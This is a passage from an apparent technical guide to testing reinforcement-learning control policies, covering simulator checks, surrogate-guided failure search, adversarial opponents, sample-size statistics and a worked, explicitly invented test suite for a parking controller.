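A reference policy helps here too. Suppose the tested policy falls from 95 to 40 percent in the second engine, while a scripted controller falls only from 94 to 90. The second engine is then not much harder, so the tested policy relied on something specific to the first. If both fall to 40, the tester should look for a mistake in the conversion. Comparing two configurations of one engine is a weaker test, because they may share the flaw. Truong, Chernova and Batra (2021), in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation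 for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*, used noisier versions of Habitat in place of a robot during the pandemic. They had turned sliding off in these versions. If it had been on in all of them, the comparison could not have exposed it.

### Policies trained in a learned simulator

Some simulators are neural networks that predict what will happen next, and these have many more errors for a policy to exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained inside a learned copy of the video game Doom. It found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing and even extinguished fireballs as they formed, but none of these worked in the real game.

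A learned simulator can predict motion accurately and still have such problems. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) compares learned simulators of a four-legged robot. One predicted the physics engine's motion more accurately than an earlier model did at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. Yet a policy that could walk in the earlier model could not walk in the more accurate one, where it fell in 15.5 percent of episodes and followed its commands only 31 percent as well as in the physics engine.

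Testers need to run policies from the same starting states in both the learned simulator and a conventional one. *PrimeSim* (2026) does this with 300 starting states for a robot arm, and measures success in both simulators before and after reinforcement learning in the learned one. If success rises only in the learned simulator, the policy has probably learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

### Comparing with a few real trials

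Two simulators can share a false assumption, such as perfect position sensing, so even a few trials on a robot add something new. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a way to combine them with many simulated runs. The tester runs n test cases both in simulation and on the robot and uses the average difference to correct the simulated success rate S from a much larger set:

corrected rate = S + (1/n) × Σᵢ (rᵢ − sᵢ)

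Here rᵢ is 1 if the policy passed test case i on the robot and 0 otherwise, and sᵢ is the same for simulation. Suppose the policy passes 90 percent of 2,000 simulated cases. In 40 paired cases, drawn at random from the same set, it passes 36 in simulation and 28 on the robot. The average of rᵢ − sᵢ is −8/40, or −20 percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is 70 percent.

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 40 pairs. If 9 cases passed only in simulation and 1 passed only on the robot, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. According to the survey, this method needs 20 to 25 percent fewer real trials than testing on the robot alone to get an interval of similar width. The reduction is modest, but the method also identifies the 9 cases that passed only in simulation, which are where an exploit is most likely to be found.

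When several policies are being compared, the survey recommends checking how well the simulator ranks them, as well as how well simulated and real results correlate. One measure penalises the simulator for putting two policies in the wrong order, with a larger penalty when their real success rates are further apart. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports strong correlations between simulated and real results for several types of robot policy. A correlation found with one set of policies may not hold for a new policy trained by reinforcement learning in that simulator, because training favours behaviour that exploits any simulator error that raises the return. At least a few of the real trials should therefore use the policy the team intends to deploy.

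## Searching for the conditions in which the policy fails

Cue-crossing, simplification and physics tests all begin with a guess about what might be wrong. Suppose a parking policy crashes only when its car faces away from the target space and another car is beside that space. A tester may never think to try that combination, but a program can search for it.

### When random sampling and sweeps are enough

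The simplest search is to draw test cases at random from the environment generator and run the policy in each. This also directly measures how often the policy fails. If it fails in 5 percent of cases, 200 episodes will contain about ten failures, so no more elaborate search is needed.

When failures are rare, random sampling takes many episodes to find one. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied policies that keep a simulated humanoid standing. A typical policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the formula given earlier for watching videos, a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall requires about 330,000 episodes, more than it took to train the policy.

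A one-parameter sweep varies one setting and holds everything else constant. For example, a tester can raise the floor's friction from 0.2 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and run 100 episodes at each value. Those 900 episodes show roughly where the success rate starts to fall. Sweeps work well when a team can list a few parameters that are likely to cause failures and each one can do so by itself.

Sweeps that vary one parameter at a time can miss failures caused by a combination of parameters. The parking policy might pass a sweep of headings with the neighbouring space empty, and a sweep of parked cars with its own car facing the right way, yet fail when its car faces the wrong way and the neighbouring space is occupied. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. With 24 parameters and ten values for each, one-parameter sweeps need 240 cases, varying every pair needs 27,600, and varying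 everything together needs 10²⁴.

### The steps of a failure search

A failure search spends its effort on the cases most likely to go wrong. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, use a parking task that illustrates the steps:

1. Write the environment as a vector, a fixed list of numbers. Parking needs 24: the target space, the car's heading, its two starting coordinates, and a 1 or 0 for each of 20 spaces to show whether a car occupies it.
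2. Define which vectors are valid. No parked car may stand in the target space, for instance, and the policy's car must start inside a set area.
3. Choose starting candidates, either at random or from failures recorded during training.
4. Score each candidate by how close it seems to failure.
5. Change the promising candidates slightly, discard any invalid results and score the rest. Hill climbing keeps one candidate and moves to its best neighbour. A genetic algorithm keeps a whole population and also combines parts of two candidates.
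6. Repeat until time runs out, then run the best candidates in the simulator and let the oracle decide whether the policy failed.

The score in step 4 can come from a simulator run. A safety margin, such as the smallest distance to a person, is a better score than pass or fail, which can't guide the search because almost every candidate passes. When simulator runs are slow, a surrogate model can estimate the score instead.

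A search can only find failures that depend on the conditions in its vector. In the maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, a search over wall layouts would never expose the corner-seeking policy. The vector must include the cheese's position, and the search must be able to move the cheese beyond its training range. A surrogate trained only on the training log won't help with this at first, because the cheese's position never varied in the log.

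### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

The policies that Uesato and colleagues studied almost never failed, which left few failures for a surrogate to learn from. Earlier versions of the same policies had failed often, so the researchers trained a network on the later part of the training log. The network predicts the probability of failure f(x, θ), where x is the starting condition and θ describes the version of the policy, mainly by how long it had trained.

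A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose that:

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

Here g is the difficulty of the starting condition and h is the weakness of the version. Weak versions fail often, which gives the network many examples from which to learn g. If the network estimates h badly for the final policy, all its predictions are off by the same factor, so their order doesn't change and it still identifies the hardest starts. The failures of real policies don't separate exactly into these two factors. If the final policy fails in ways that earlier versions never did, the network has no examples from which to predict those failures.

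The program drew 1,000 random tracks for a driving policy, or 10,000 starting poses for a humanoid, and ran the policy only in the case with the highest predicted risk. It repeated this until the policy failed. For the median policy, the expected number of episodes before a failure dropped from 1,000 to 5 in driving and from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid. The median reductions were 198-fold and 3,100-fold. Total computing time for the humanoid fell by less, from 77 hours to about an hour and a quarter, because training its predictor took 70 minutes.

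The researchers also compared 50 humanoid policies saved at different points in training. Random testing produced no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The guided method found a policy more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have picked. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so the last checkpoint was not necessarily the safest.

### INDAGO and the training log

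Uesato and colleagues only picked the best test case from a random pool, whereas INDAGO, Biagiola and Tonella's tool, also improves the cases it has. Its surrogate is a small neural network that predicts the probability of failure from the environment vector. The network is trained on the recorded outcomes of the policy's training episodes, except the earliest ones, because a policy that still acts almost at random fails everywhere.

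INDAGO selects what to change by calculating how sensitive the failure prediction is to each number in the vector, as some saliency maps do for pixels. If the car's heading has the largest effect and a higher value raises the prediction, the tool increases the heading.

Biagiola and Tonella tested the parking policy, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car. Each method proposed 100 cases, and the table gives the number of failures, averaged over ten runs. Both INDAGO versions in the table start from training failures and use the sensitivity calculation.

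| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cases | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best cases from a random pool | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| INDAGO, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The surrogates behind these results were inaccurate. On held-out Parking cases, only 24 percent of predicted failures were real, and the surrogate identified only 17 percent of real failures. These errors are tolerable in a search because the simulator checks every proposed case, so a wrong prediction wastes one run.

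The genetic algorithm found the most failures, but many were near-copies. To measure this, the researchers sorted all failing cases into k clusters and calculated how evenly a method's failures were spread:

H = −Σᵢ ηᵢ log₂ ηᵢ / log₂ k

Here ηᵢ is the share of the failures in cluster i. H is 0 if all the failures are in one cluster and 1 if every cluster has the same number of failures. On Parking, H was 0.02 for the genetic algorithm's 27 failures and 0.93 for hill climbing's 13. Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing for this reason.

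### Diversity as a second objective

*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) introduces INDAGO-Nexus, which builds on INDAGO and searches directly for variety. It gives each candidate one score for the surrogate's failure prediction and another for the candidate's distance from the cases already selected.

With two scores, there is usually no single best candidate, so the program keeps those that no other candidate beats on both, a set called the Pareto front. In the version that the researchers compared with INDAGO, it picks the front's "knee point", beyond which a small gain on one score means a large loss on the other. It adds that candidate to an archive and restarts the search, steering it away from the archived case.

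On Parking, INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures than INDAGO's genetic algorithm, with medians of 10 and 14.5 over 50 runs, but its failures fell into 7 clusters of behaviour, compared with 5 for the genetic algorithm. This is an improvement despite the lower total, because a tester learns little more from ten almost identical crashes than from one. In driving, the number of clusters rose from 3 to 5.5. For the humanoid, both tools had a median of one cluster.

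### DreamTest: generating whole episodes

These surrogates predict the outcome directly from the starting conditions. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead use a learned model to generate the steps in between. Their tool, DreamTest, trains this model on every step recorded in the training log. Given a new environment vector, the model predicts the policy's action, the next state, the probability that the episode ends at that step, and whether such an ending would be a failure. It then feeds its predictions into the next step, so neither the simulator nor the policy has to run.

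To score a test case c, DreamTest generates K episodes. In each one, it multiplies the failure prediction at every step by the probability that the episode ends exactly there, and adds up the results. The score is the average over the K episodes:

s(c) = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ qₖ,ₜ × yₖ,ₜ

qₖ,ₜ = dₖ,ₜ × (1 − dₖ,₁) × (1 − dₖ,₂) × … × (1 − dₖ,ₜ₋₁)

Here yₖ,ₜ is the failure prediction at step t of episode k, and dₖ,ₜ is the probability that the episode ends at that step if it has lasted that long. Any probability left over when the generated episode stops goes to its last step. Suppose an episode has three steps, with ending probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 at the first two and failure predictions of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The weights are 0.1, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the remaining 0.45, so the episode scores 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.18 = 0.605.

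The weighting matters because the model learns to predict failure only from the final states of recorded episodes, so its predictions for a car mid-manoeuvre mean little unless the episode is likely to end there.

Xu and colleagues used three benchmarks adapted from the INDAGO work. Each method proposed 50 cases, and a failure counted as novel if its environment vector matched no failure in the training log. The table shows averages over ten runs for the best combination of surrogate and search, using an ensemble of ten surrogates.

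| Benchmark | Task | DreamTest | Best rival | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Park in the target space | 14.5 | 11.2 | 29% |
| Humanoid | Stay upright for 300 steps | 21.5 | 17.6 | 22% |
| DonkeyCar | Drive around a track using a camera | 12.2 | 6.8 | 79% |

The Humanoid gain could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Hill climbing worked best on Parking, while ranking a random pool, as Uesato and colleagues had done, worked best on the other two. A team with a new policy won't know in advance which method will work better, but ranking is a sensible first choice because it is fast. A DonkeyCar run took under half an hour with ranking and 30 to 40 hours with hill climbing, which kept producing invalid roads.

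Generating the episode helped most when the outcome depended on a long interaction with the surroundings. Removing this step cut the quality of the ranking by more than half on DonkeyCar but hardly changed it on Humanoid, where the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

Like other surrogates, DreamTest is less accurate outside its training data. On Parking, it ranked a random failing case above a random passing one about 82 percent of the time. For target spaces missing from the training data, this dropped to 63 percent. A tester who extends the search beyond the training range should therefore also run some random cases there and add their results to the surrogate's data.

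### Old labels and replayed failures

A training log records how the policy performed at the time, before it had finished learning. Xu and colleagues reran thousands of logged cases with the final policy to see how many results still held.

| Benchmark | Cases rerun | Results that changed | Failure rate in the log | Failure rate when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 91 | 2.6% | 1.4% |
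| Humanoid | 10,658 | 845 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 518 | 11.5% | 12.8% |

On Parking, 71 of the old failures, more than half, had become passes, and 20 passes had become failures. DonkeyCar's failure rate moved only slightly, but one result in ten had changed. Some of these changes may be noise, because each case ran only once and outcomes can vary between runs. Still, a surrogate that predicts the old labels well may be predicting the mistakes of an earlier policy. Rerunning a sample of the log with the final policy shows how serious the problem is.

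A second problem can arise when the search starts from known failures. On DonkeyCar, DreamTest's genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 proposals, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of failures in the log, which left 3.8 new ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the surrogate identified the dangerous area around each old failure so precisely that the search never left it.

This casts some doubt on the earlier INDAGO totals, which did not exclude copies. In Biagiola and Tonella's own comparison, rerunning old training failures exposed 31 failures on Parking, more than either version of INDAGO in the table. A replayed failure is still a real fault if the final policy fails again, and replaying takes little compute, so it makes sense to do it first. The results should go in a separate column from new discoveries.

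Counting only new vectors can still include near-duplicates. Xu and colleagues treat two cases as the same only if every number matches to four decimal places, so moving a car by a millimetre could produce a "novel" failure. They therefore also count clusters of behaviour, repeating the count with the total number of clusters set to each value from 2 to 40, because a single choice could favour one method.

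### States at the edge of safety

The searches described so far vary how an episode begins. A policy that starts well may never reach the dangerous situations that come later, so *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) searches for those situations directly.

Their program searches, without using the policy, for a sequence of actions that completes the task. It tries one action after another, and when it reaches an unsafe state, such as Super Mario falling into a pit, it backs up and tries something else. The points where it had to back up are boundary states, where one action leads to unavoidable failure while another still leads to the goal.

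Each test replays the recorded actions up to a boundary state and then hands control to the policy. In the Super Mario experiments, the policy had to survive for 40 steps, and the researchers repeated every test ten times. A policy that could only run and jump to the right failed 10 percent of the basic tests, and one with a larger set of actions failed about 38 percent. Tests that started a few steps before or after the boundary exposed further failures. The search took minutes on a laptop, while training had taken days on a cluster.

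Because the recorded route continues safely from every starting point, a failed test can't be blamed on an impossible situation, at least if the game has little randomness. But the policy might never have reached that situation by itself. The failure shows that it can't recover from that situation, which matters most if a push, a sensor fault or another driver could put it there.

The method also needs a route that solves the task, and finding one by trial and error gets harder as the number of possible actions grows. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) add that a single route may not pass near every kind of danger in a complex environment.

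### Opponents trained to defeat the policy

In a task with other agents, a tester can search for failures by freezing the policy and training one of those agents as an opponent that earns reward when the policy fails. The frozen policy is part of the opponent's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning works.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversarial opponents to make simulated robots fail. In one game, a runner has to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47 percent of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86 percent after less than 3 percent of the training steps the runner had received. The adversarial blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions, never standing up, and the runner fell over by itself.

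To check whether the unfamiliar sight of a robot on the ground was enough to confuse the runner, the researchers tested one opponent that lay limp and another that moved at random. Each won less than 1 percent of games. They then hid the opponent's position from the runner by replacing it with a constant value. The runner won 99 percent of games against the trained opponent, although it did worse than before against a normal one. The trained opponent had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed, rather than by physically blocking it.

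Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The first opponent got KataGo to end the game too early, but only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all. The researchers blocked that trick and repeated the search. The second opponent won differently, by getting KataGo to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won over 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting but lost to human amateurs.

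That last fact is a useful check, because an opponent that beats the policy may simply be a better player, which reveals no particular flaw. If ordinary players who lose to the policy can beat the opponent, the opponent must be exploiting a specific weakness in the policy.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against the known weakness and defeated all of them with newly trained opponents. One opponent won 91 percent of its games against a defended program playing at a superhuman setting, using a trick that did not involve rings. A search that only repeats old attacks and finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a policy is robust.

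Many control tasks have no opponent, but a tester can add one by letting a second policy choose, for example, the pushes on a walking robot or the friction of the floor. These disturbances need realistic limits, because an opponent that can push with any force can always knock the robot over.

### What a found failure means

A search targets cases in which the policy is likely to fail, so the share of them that fail doesn't measure how often the policy fails in ordinary use. On Humanoid, 43 percent of DreamTest's proposals were novel failures, but the policy failed in only 6.6 percent of the logged cases that Xu and colleagues reran.

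Uesato and colleagues show how to get an unbiased failure rate from a guided search. The program draws random cases but keeps each one only with probability √f(x), where f is the surrogate's prediction. It runs the policy in the n cases it kept and calculates:

p̂ = Z × (1/n) × Σᵢ cᵢ / √f(xᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if the policy failed in case i and 0 otherwise, and Z is the average of √f over a large random sample. Suppose 1 percent of cases are hard, with f = 0.25, and the rest are easy, with f = 0.0001. Then Z = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0149, and about 336 of 1,000 kept cases will be hard. If 84 of those fail and no easy case does, the raw failure rate is 8.4 percent, but p̂ = 0.0149 × (84 / 0.5) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0025, or 0.25 percent.

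For the humanoid, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 percent confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. The estimate becomes unstable if the surrogate fails to predict a kind of failure. In the example, one failure in an "easy" case would add 0.15 percentage points to the estimate. The tester also needs to know how likely each case was to be chosen, which hill climbing and genetic algorithms don't provide, so those methods require a separate random sample.

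A search that maximises failure will tend to find cases no policy could solve, such as a car boxed in on every side, unless the validity rules exclude them. To check for such cases, Biagiola and Tonella trained their policies further on all the failures they had found. The policies learned to pass every one, so all the cases were solvable. If a policy had still failed a case, that would not have proved the case impossible, since the extra training might have been too short.

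Failures that look alike may share a cause, but clustering can't establish that. It groups cars that leave the road in the same way, whether the cause was a misjudged bend or a shadow mistaken for the kerb. One cause can also produce failures that look different. Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and every new opponent still exploited a ring-shaped group, varying its size, position and surroundings in ways that mattered little to a human player.

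A cluster therefore suggests a hypothesis that a designed test can check. Suppose most of a parking policy's crashes involve a car that starts facing away from its space with a neighbour parked beside it. The tester can build four sets of layouts, with the car facing towards or away from the space and the neighbour present or absent, and keep everything else the same. If only one combination fails, the crashes depend on both conditions together. If the policy crashes whenever the car faces away, the neighbour was a coincidence. If all four sets pass, the crashes found by the search had something else in common.

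## Assembling a test suite for a control task and a navigation task

The tests described so far vary in how much time and compute they need, and some become less informative each time developers see the results. A test suite therefore runs them in layers. Tests that need little time or compute run often and eliminate poor policies early, while the team saves the more demanding tests and the single-use ones for the few policies that remain.

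### Five layers, in the order they run

In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price*, Kshirsagar and Rypkema (2026) ran 200 episodes of a simulated robot-arm task on eight rented graphics processors in parallel. The run took 38 minutes and cost $3.49, or about 1.75 cents per episode. The table applies that price to a hypothetical project with 40 checkpoints, eight candidate policies and one finalist.

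| Layer | Episodes | Cost | Shortcuts it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick checks on every checkpoint | 40 × 150 | $105 | Reward loopholes that raise the return but not the measured outcome; memorised layouts |
| Designed tests on each candidate | 8 × 2,000 | $279 | Suspected proxy cues, fixed routines, simulator flaws |
| Failure search on the finalist | 2,000 | $35 | Shortcuts that fail only under combinations nobody thought to test |
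| Held-out set, opened once | 600 | $10 | Shortcuts that survived because developers tuned the policy to earlier tests |
| Video review | 60 of the held-out episodes | About two hours of work | Visible faults that no check covers |

Simulation costs about $430. Simulating a simple navigation task can cost far less, since the 405 runs in the wall-sliding study took under a minute. Writing the designed tests will usually cost more than running them.

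Testing on the held-out set comes after every choice between policies, because a score used to choose a policy overestimates how good that policy is. Video review comes last because it is meant to find faults that the checks don't cover, not to count failures.

The search for failures needs a guide other than the return. In Cart Pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, every successful test case earns the same reward, as Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their method starts with the settings that should make the task hardest, such as a high initial speed. It then spreads later cases evenly over the remaining range, because a policy can pass a hard case and fail an easier one. The method reduced testing effort by more than half compared with random sampling.

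The suite itself needs testing first. In five of Kshirsagar and Rypkema's 200 scenarios, the box started directly above its goal, and the checker recorded a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the arm had moved. A policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5 percent. One of their trained policies succeeded in only 2.6 percent of the other 195 scenarios, so the error was about as large as the result. A team can find such errors by running three controls. A scripted controller that does the task properly should pass every test, a policy that does nothing should pass none, and a policy deliberately trained to use a shortcut should fail the test aimed at that shortcut.

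### Writing tests as rules

CheckList began as a method for testing language software. Testers write templates and state how the output should change when the input changes, and a program turns each template into thousands of test cases. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, adapted it to a reinforcement-learning agent that plays a strategy game. Each player buys buildings that produce troops, and the troops attack the other player's bases. The agent chooses a purchase by predicting what would happen after each option, and the rules check those predictions:

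- A static rule checks one predicted state. For example, a player can't have troops of a certain type without a building that produces them.
- A transition rule compares one state with the next. A base's health can never increase.
- A symmetry rule changes the input in a way that should change the prediction correspondingly. If the top and bottom halves of the map swap places, so should the predicted troops.

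The agent won 80 to 90 percent of its games against several other agents. In one game it lost, the researchers examined 103,520 predictions and found that the opponent's top base gained health in 26,540 of them, a pattern they could not have detected from the win rate.

Lam and colleagues also gave a 30-minute tutorial to seven graduate students who had taken a course on reinforcement learning, then asked them to write rules. The students wrote 126, of which the researchers judged 98 to be sound, 12 to describe something suspicious but possible, and 16 to be wrong. About one rule in eight would have raised false alarms, so a second person should review each rule. The number of rules a participant wrote was a poor measure of coverage. One wrote 41 usable rules, mostly about whether values were within range, while another wrote 13 that covered ten different kinds of error. The study had no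 comparison group, so it shows that people can write useful rules quickly but not that this method finds more faults than others.

Static and transition rules of this kind only work for agents that plan using predictions a tester can read. Symmetry rules work for a wider range of agents. For example, if a tester mirrors a car park from left to right, a parking policy should steer in the opposite direction.

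### Single-skill experiments

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) describes bsuite, a set of small experiments that each target one or two abilities. Each experiment is meant to be targeted, simple, challenging, scalable and fast. bsuite groups the results under seven headings, including memory, exploration and generalisation. A full run for one standard algorithm cost less than $6 at 2019 prices.

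In the memory experiment, the agent sees a signal of +1 or −1 at the first step and must repeat it at the last. The researchers lengthened the episode from 1 to 100 steps. One agent with memory did well in episodes of up to 30 steps but no better than chance in longer ones. This was easy to trace to its training method, which passed error signals back through only 30 steps.

bsuite trains a new agent on every experiment, so it tests learning algorithms, not finished policies. A tester can still borrow the idea of changing one difficulty in small steps. For a navigation policy, this could be the number of turns between the start and the goal. A sudden drop after the sixth turn says much more about the cause than an average over all routes.

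### Selecting difficult cases to reuse

Failures found by searching against one policy may be peculiar to it, and some may be impossible for any policy. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, use a group of m policies to select cases that are difficult but solvable. Each policy runs the case x, which gets the score:

difficulty(x) = (number of policies that fail x) / m, or 0 if they all fail

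If 12 of 15 policies fail, the score is 0.8. If all 15 fail, it is 0, because the case may be unsolvable. To keep the suite varied, the method sorts cases into cells by how much the policies' observations vary and how confident the policies are in their actions. It keeps only the hardest case in each cell.

Betten and colleagues tested this on four small Atari-style games, counting a failure if the game ended within ten steps. They first collected failures of a single policy and ran 20 other policies on them. The others failed 24 percent of these cases in Breakout but 88 percent in Space Invaders, so the usefulness of one policy's failures for testing others depended heavily on the game. Using 15 policies to select cases raised the failure rates by roughly 5 to 17 percentage points. Solvability was also a serious problem. In Seaquest, 89 percent of the single-policy failures could be passed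 by at least one policy, but in Space Invaders only 38 percent could. The work required rises in proportion to the number of policies, while each extra policy adds less difficulty than the one before.

This scoring rule can discard the mazes that expose a shortcut. If all 15 policies learned to run to the top right corner, they will all fail when the cheese is elsewhere, and the rule will classify those mazes as unsolvable. The group therefore needs at least one policy trained without the cue, or a planner that solves the task as intended.

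### One wrapper for every test

A suite with dozens of tests is hard to maintain if each has its own copy of the simulator. Gimitest, the tool described by Gross and colleagues, avoids this by wrapping two functions that most simulators share: reset, which starts an episode, and step, which carries out one action. Testers can insert their own code before and after each function. For a parking test that needs a second empty space, the sequence is:

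1. The simulator's reset function builds an ordinary layout.
2. The tester's code removes one more parked car.
3. After every step, more of the tester's code checks for contact and records the car's position.
4. A logger saves the observations, actions and rewards.

Gross and colleagues varied the initial push on a simulated spacecraft that had to land on the Moon. In random tests, the policy was especially unsafe when the push was downwards and to the right. They also found more than 100 cases in which a policy balanced a pole from one starting angle but failed from a smaller, easier one.

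Gimitest does not yet run tests in parallel, and its developers have not studied environments that depend on outside simulators, such as the driving simulator CARLA. Kshirsagar and Rypkema's software derives each episode's random seed from the episode's number, so the work can be split across eight separate processes and still produce exactly the same episodes as one. To make two runs of a suite comparable, *RoboScope Kit* (2026) recommends using the same episodes and rules for both, and its developers record the episode list, checkpoint, software versions and hardware.

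### How many episodes a pass requires

A perfect score over a few episodes is weak evidence. Martini, Eirale and colleagues (2022) tested four indoor navigation policies on five episodes each in *PIC4RL-GYM*, and all four scored 5 out of 5. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate of each policy extends down to 48 percent. Even 20 successes in 20 trials give a lower limit of 83.2 percent (*Physical AI*).

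If a policy completes 300 independent episodes without a failure, the upper 95 percent bound on its failure rate is about 1 percent, by the formula given earlier for watching videos. For n episodes without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n. If the policy fails 3 of 300 episodes, the exact two-sided 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent. A tester who reports only "99 percent success" leaves out the possibility that the true failure rate is almost 3 percent.

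According to *Physical AI*, each policy needs 356 independent trials for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60 and 70 percent. *RoboDojo* (2026), the benchmark paper, describes 12 generalisation tasks, each with 25 ordinary episodes and 25 with changed backgrounds, objects and lighting. With 25 episodes, the margin of error on one task can be almost 20 percentage points. Only pooling all 12 tasks, which gives 300 episodes per condition, can reliably show a moderate drop.

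A graded score can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, gives an example in which 18 trials with a continuous score established a difference that would otherwise have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) introduces a procedure that uses such scores and checks the evidence as trials come in, so testing can stop early. Stopping early with an ordinary confidence interval is a mistake, because a tester who keeps checking will eventually see a good result by luck. A graded score can also hide a shortcut. For example, scoring a car by its distance from the nearest parking space would give full marks to a car in the wrong space.

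### When a suite has forty tests

Suppose each test has a 5 percent chance of failing a policy that has no fault. If 40 such tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87

A sound policy would therefore fail the suite 87 percent of the time. Tests of one policy are rarely fully independent, so the true figure may be lower, but the average number of false alarms is still two.

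*Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests the Bonferroni correction for studies with many comparisons. The correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 40 tests, this gives 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125 per test, which keeps the overall rate at or below 5 percent but makes each test more likely to miss a real fault.

Simulated episodes take little compute, so another option is to rerun each failed test on new episodes and count the failure only if the test fails again. This reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.05² = 0.0025 per test and about 10 percent for the suite. But a fault that a single run detects 80 percent of the time will be counted only 64 percent of the time, because both runs must detect it. The team has to set the rerun rule before testing starts, because otherwise it may keep rerunning a test until it passes.

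### An invented suite for a parking controller

All the numbers in this example are invented. A policy has to park a car in a numbered space. It receives the space's coordinates, the car's position, heading and speed, and the readings of distance sensors around the car. In every training layout, parked cars filled every space except the target, so a policy could learn to look for the only gap and ignore the coordinates.

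In the table, a car "parks" if it stops within 0.3 m of the target's centre and within 10 degrees of its direction, stays there for two seconds, and touches no other car or wall on the way. A scripted planner with a full map serves as the reference.

| Test | Change | Oracle | Episodes | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary parking | New layouts from the training generator | Parks in target | 300 | At least 285 |
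| Second gap | One more parked car removed | Parks in target; log use of the other space | 300 | At least 285, with at most 3 in the other space |
| Empty car park | All parked cars removed | Parks in target | 300 | At least 285 |
| Mirror | Ordinary layouts reflected left to right | Parks in target | 300 | At least 285 |
| Push | Car moved 0.3 m sideways halfway through | Parks in target | 300 | At least 285 |
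| Finer physics | Time step halved, same rate of decisions | Parks in target | 300 | At least 285 |
| Failure search | Start, heading and parked cars varied | No crash in cases the planner solves | 2,000 | No such crash |
| Held-out set | Car parks of new shapes, any number of gaps | Parks in target | 600 | At most 19 failures |
| Video review | Random held-out episodes from two angles | Two reviewers | 60 | No breach of the written rules that the checks missed |

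A policy with a true success rate of 97 percent will get at least 285 successes out of 300 about 98 percent of the time, while one with a rate of 93 percent will do so about 10 percent of the time. The held-out threshold of 19 failures is the highest that keeps the upper limit of the 95 percent interval for the failure rate below 5 percent.

A quick check of each checkpoint runs the first three tests for 50 episodes each. This is enough to show a large change during training, but not enough for a firm conclusion.

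### The verdict on two parking policies

The team trains eight policies that differ only in training seed. Policy A has the highest average return and B the second highest. In 20 videos of ordinary episodes, A parks smoothly at the first attempt, while B often stops to correct its steering. A is the obvious choice based on return and video.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return (maximum 1) | 0.96 | 0.94 |
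| Ordinary parking | 294 | 290 |
| Second gap: parks in target | 153 | 287 |
| Second gap: parks in other space | 141 | 2 |
| Empty car park | 22 | 291 |
| Mirror | 293 | 288 |
| Push | 291 | 287 |
| Finer physics | 295 | 289 |

A parks skilfully in the wrong space almost half the time. According to the log, in 138 of those 141 episodes the wrong space was nearer to the car's starting point than the right one. So A has probably learned to drive into the nearest gap. This also explains why it fails in the empty car park, which has no gaps between cars.

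The empty car park test alone would have been weaker evidence that A uses the shortcut, because a policy might get confused for other reasons when its distance sensors detect nothing. The test with a second gap leaves most of the scene unchanged, and A makes the mistake we would expect if it used the shortcut. B trained on the same kind of layouts and passes both tests, so this training doesn't make the tests impossible to pass.

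An average over the six designed tests would obscure this result. A's average is 75 percent, and it would rise with every extra test that left only one gap. RoboDojo averages scores within each ability before combining those averages, so that an ability with many tasks doesn't dominate. That is sensible for ranking policies, but a test for a known shortcut needs its own pass mark. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) sets this kind of rule for robot arms, requiring a policy to meet all five thresholds, including zero collisions. A threshold of zero is strict only over many episodes, since a policy that collides in an average of one episode in 100 has a 50 percent chance of completing 68 episodes without a collision.

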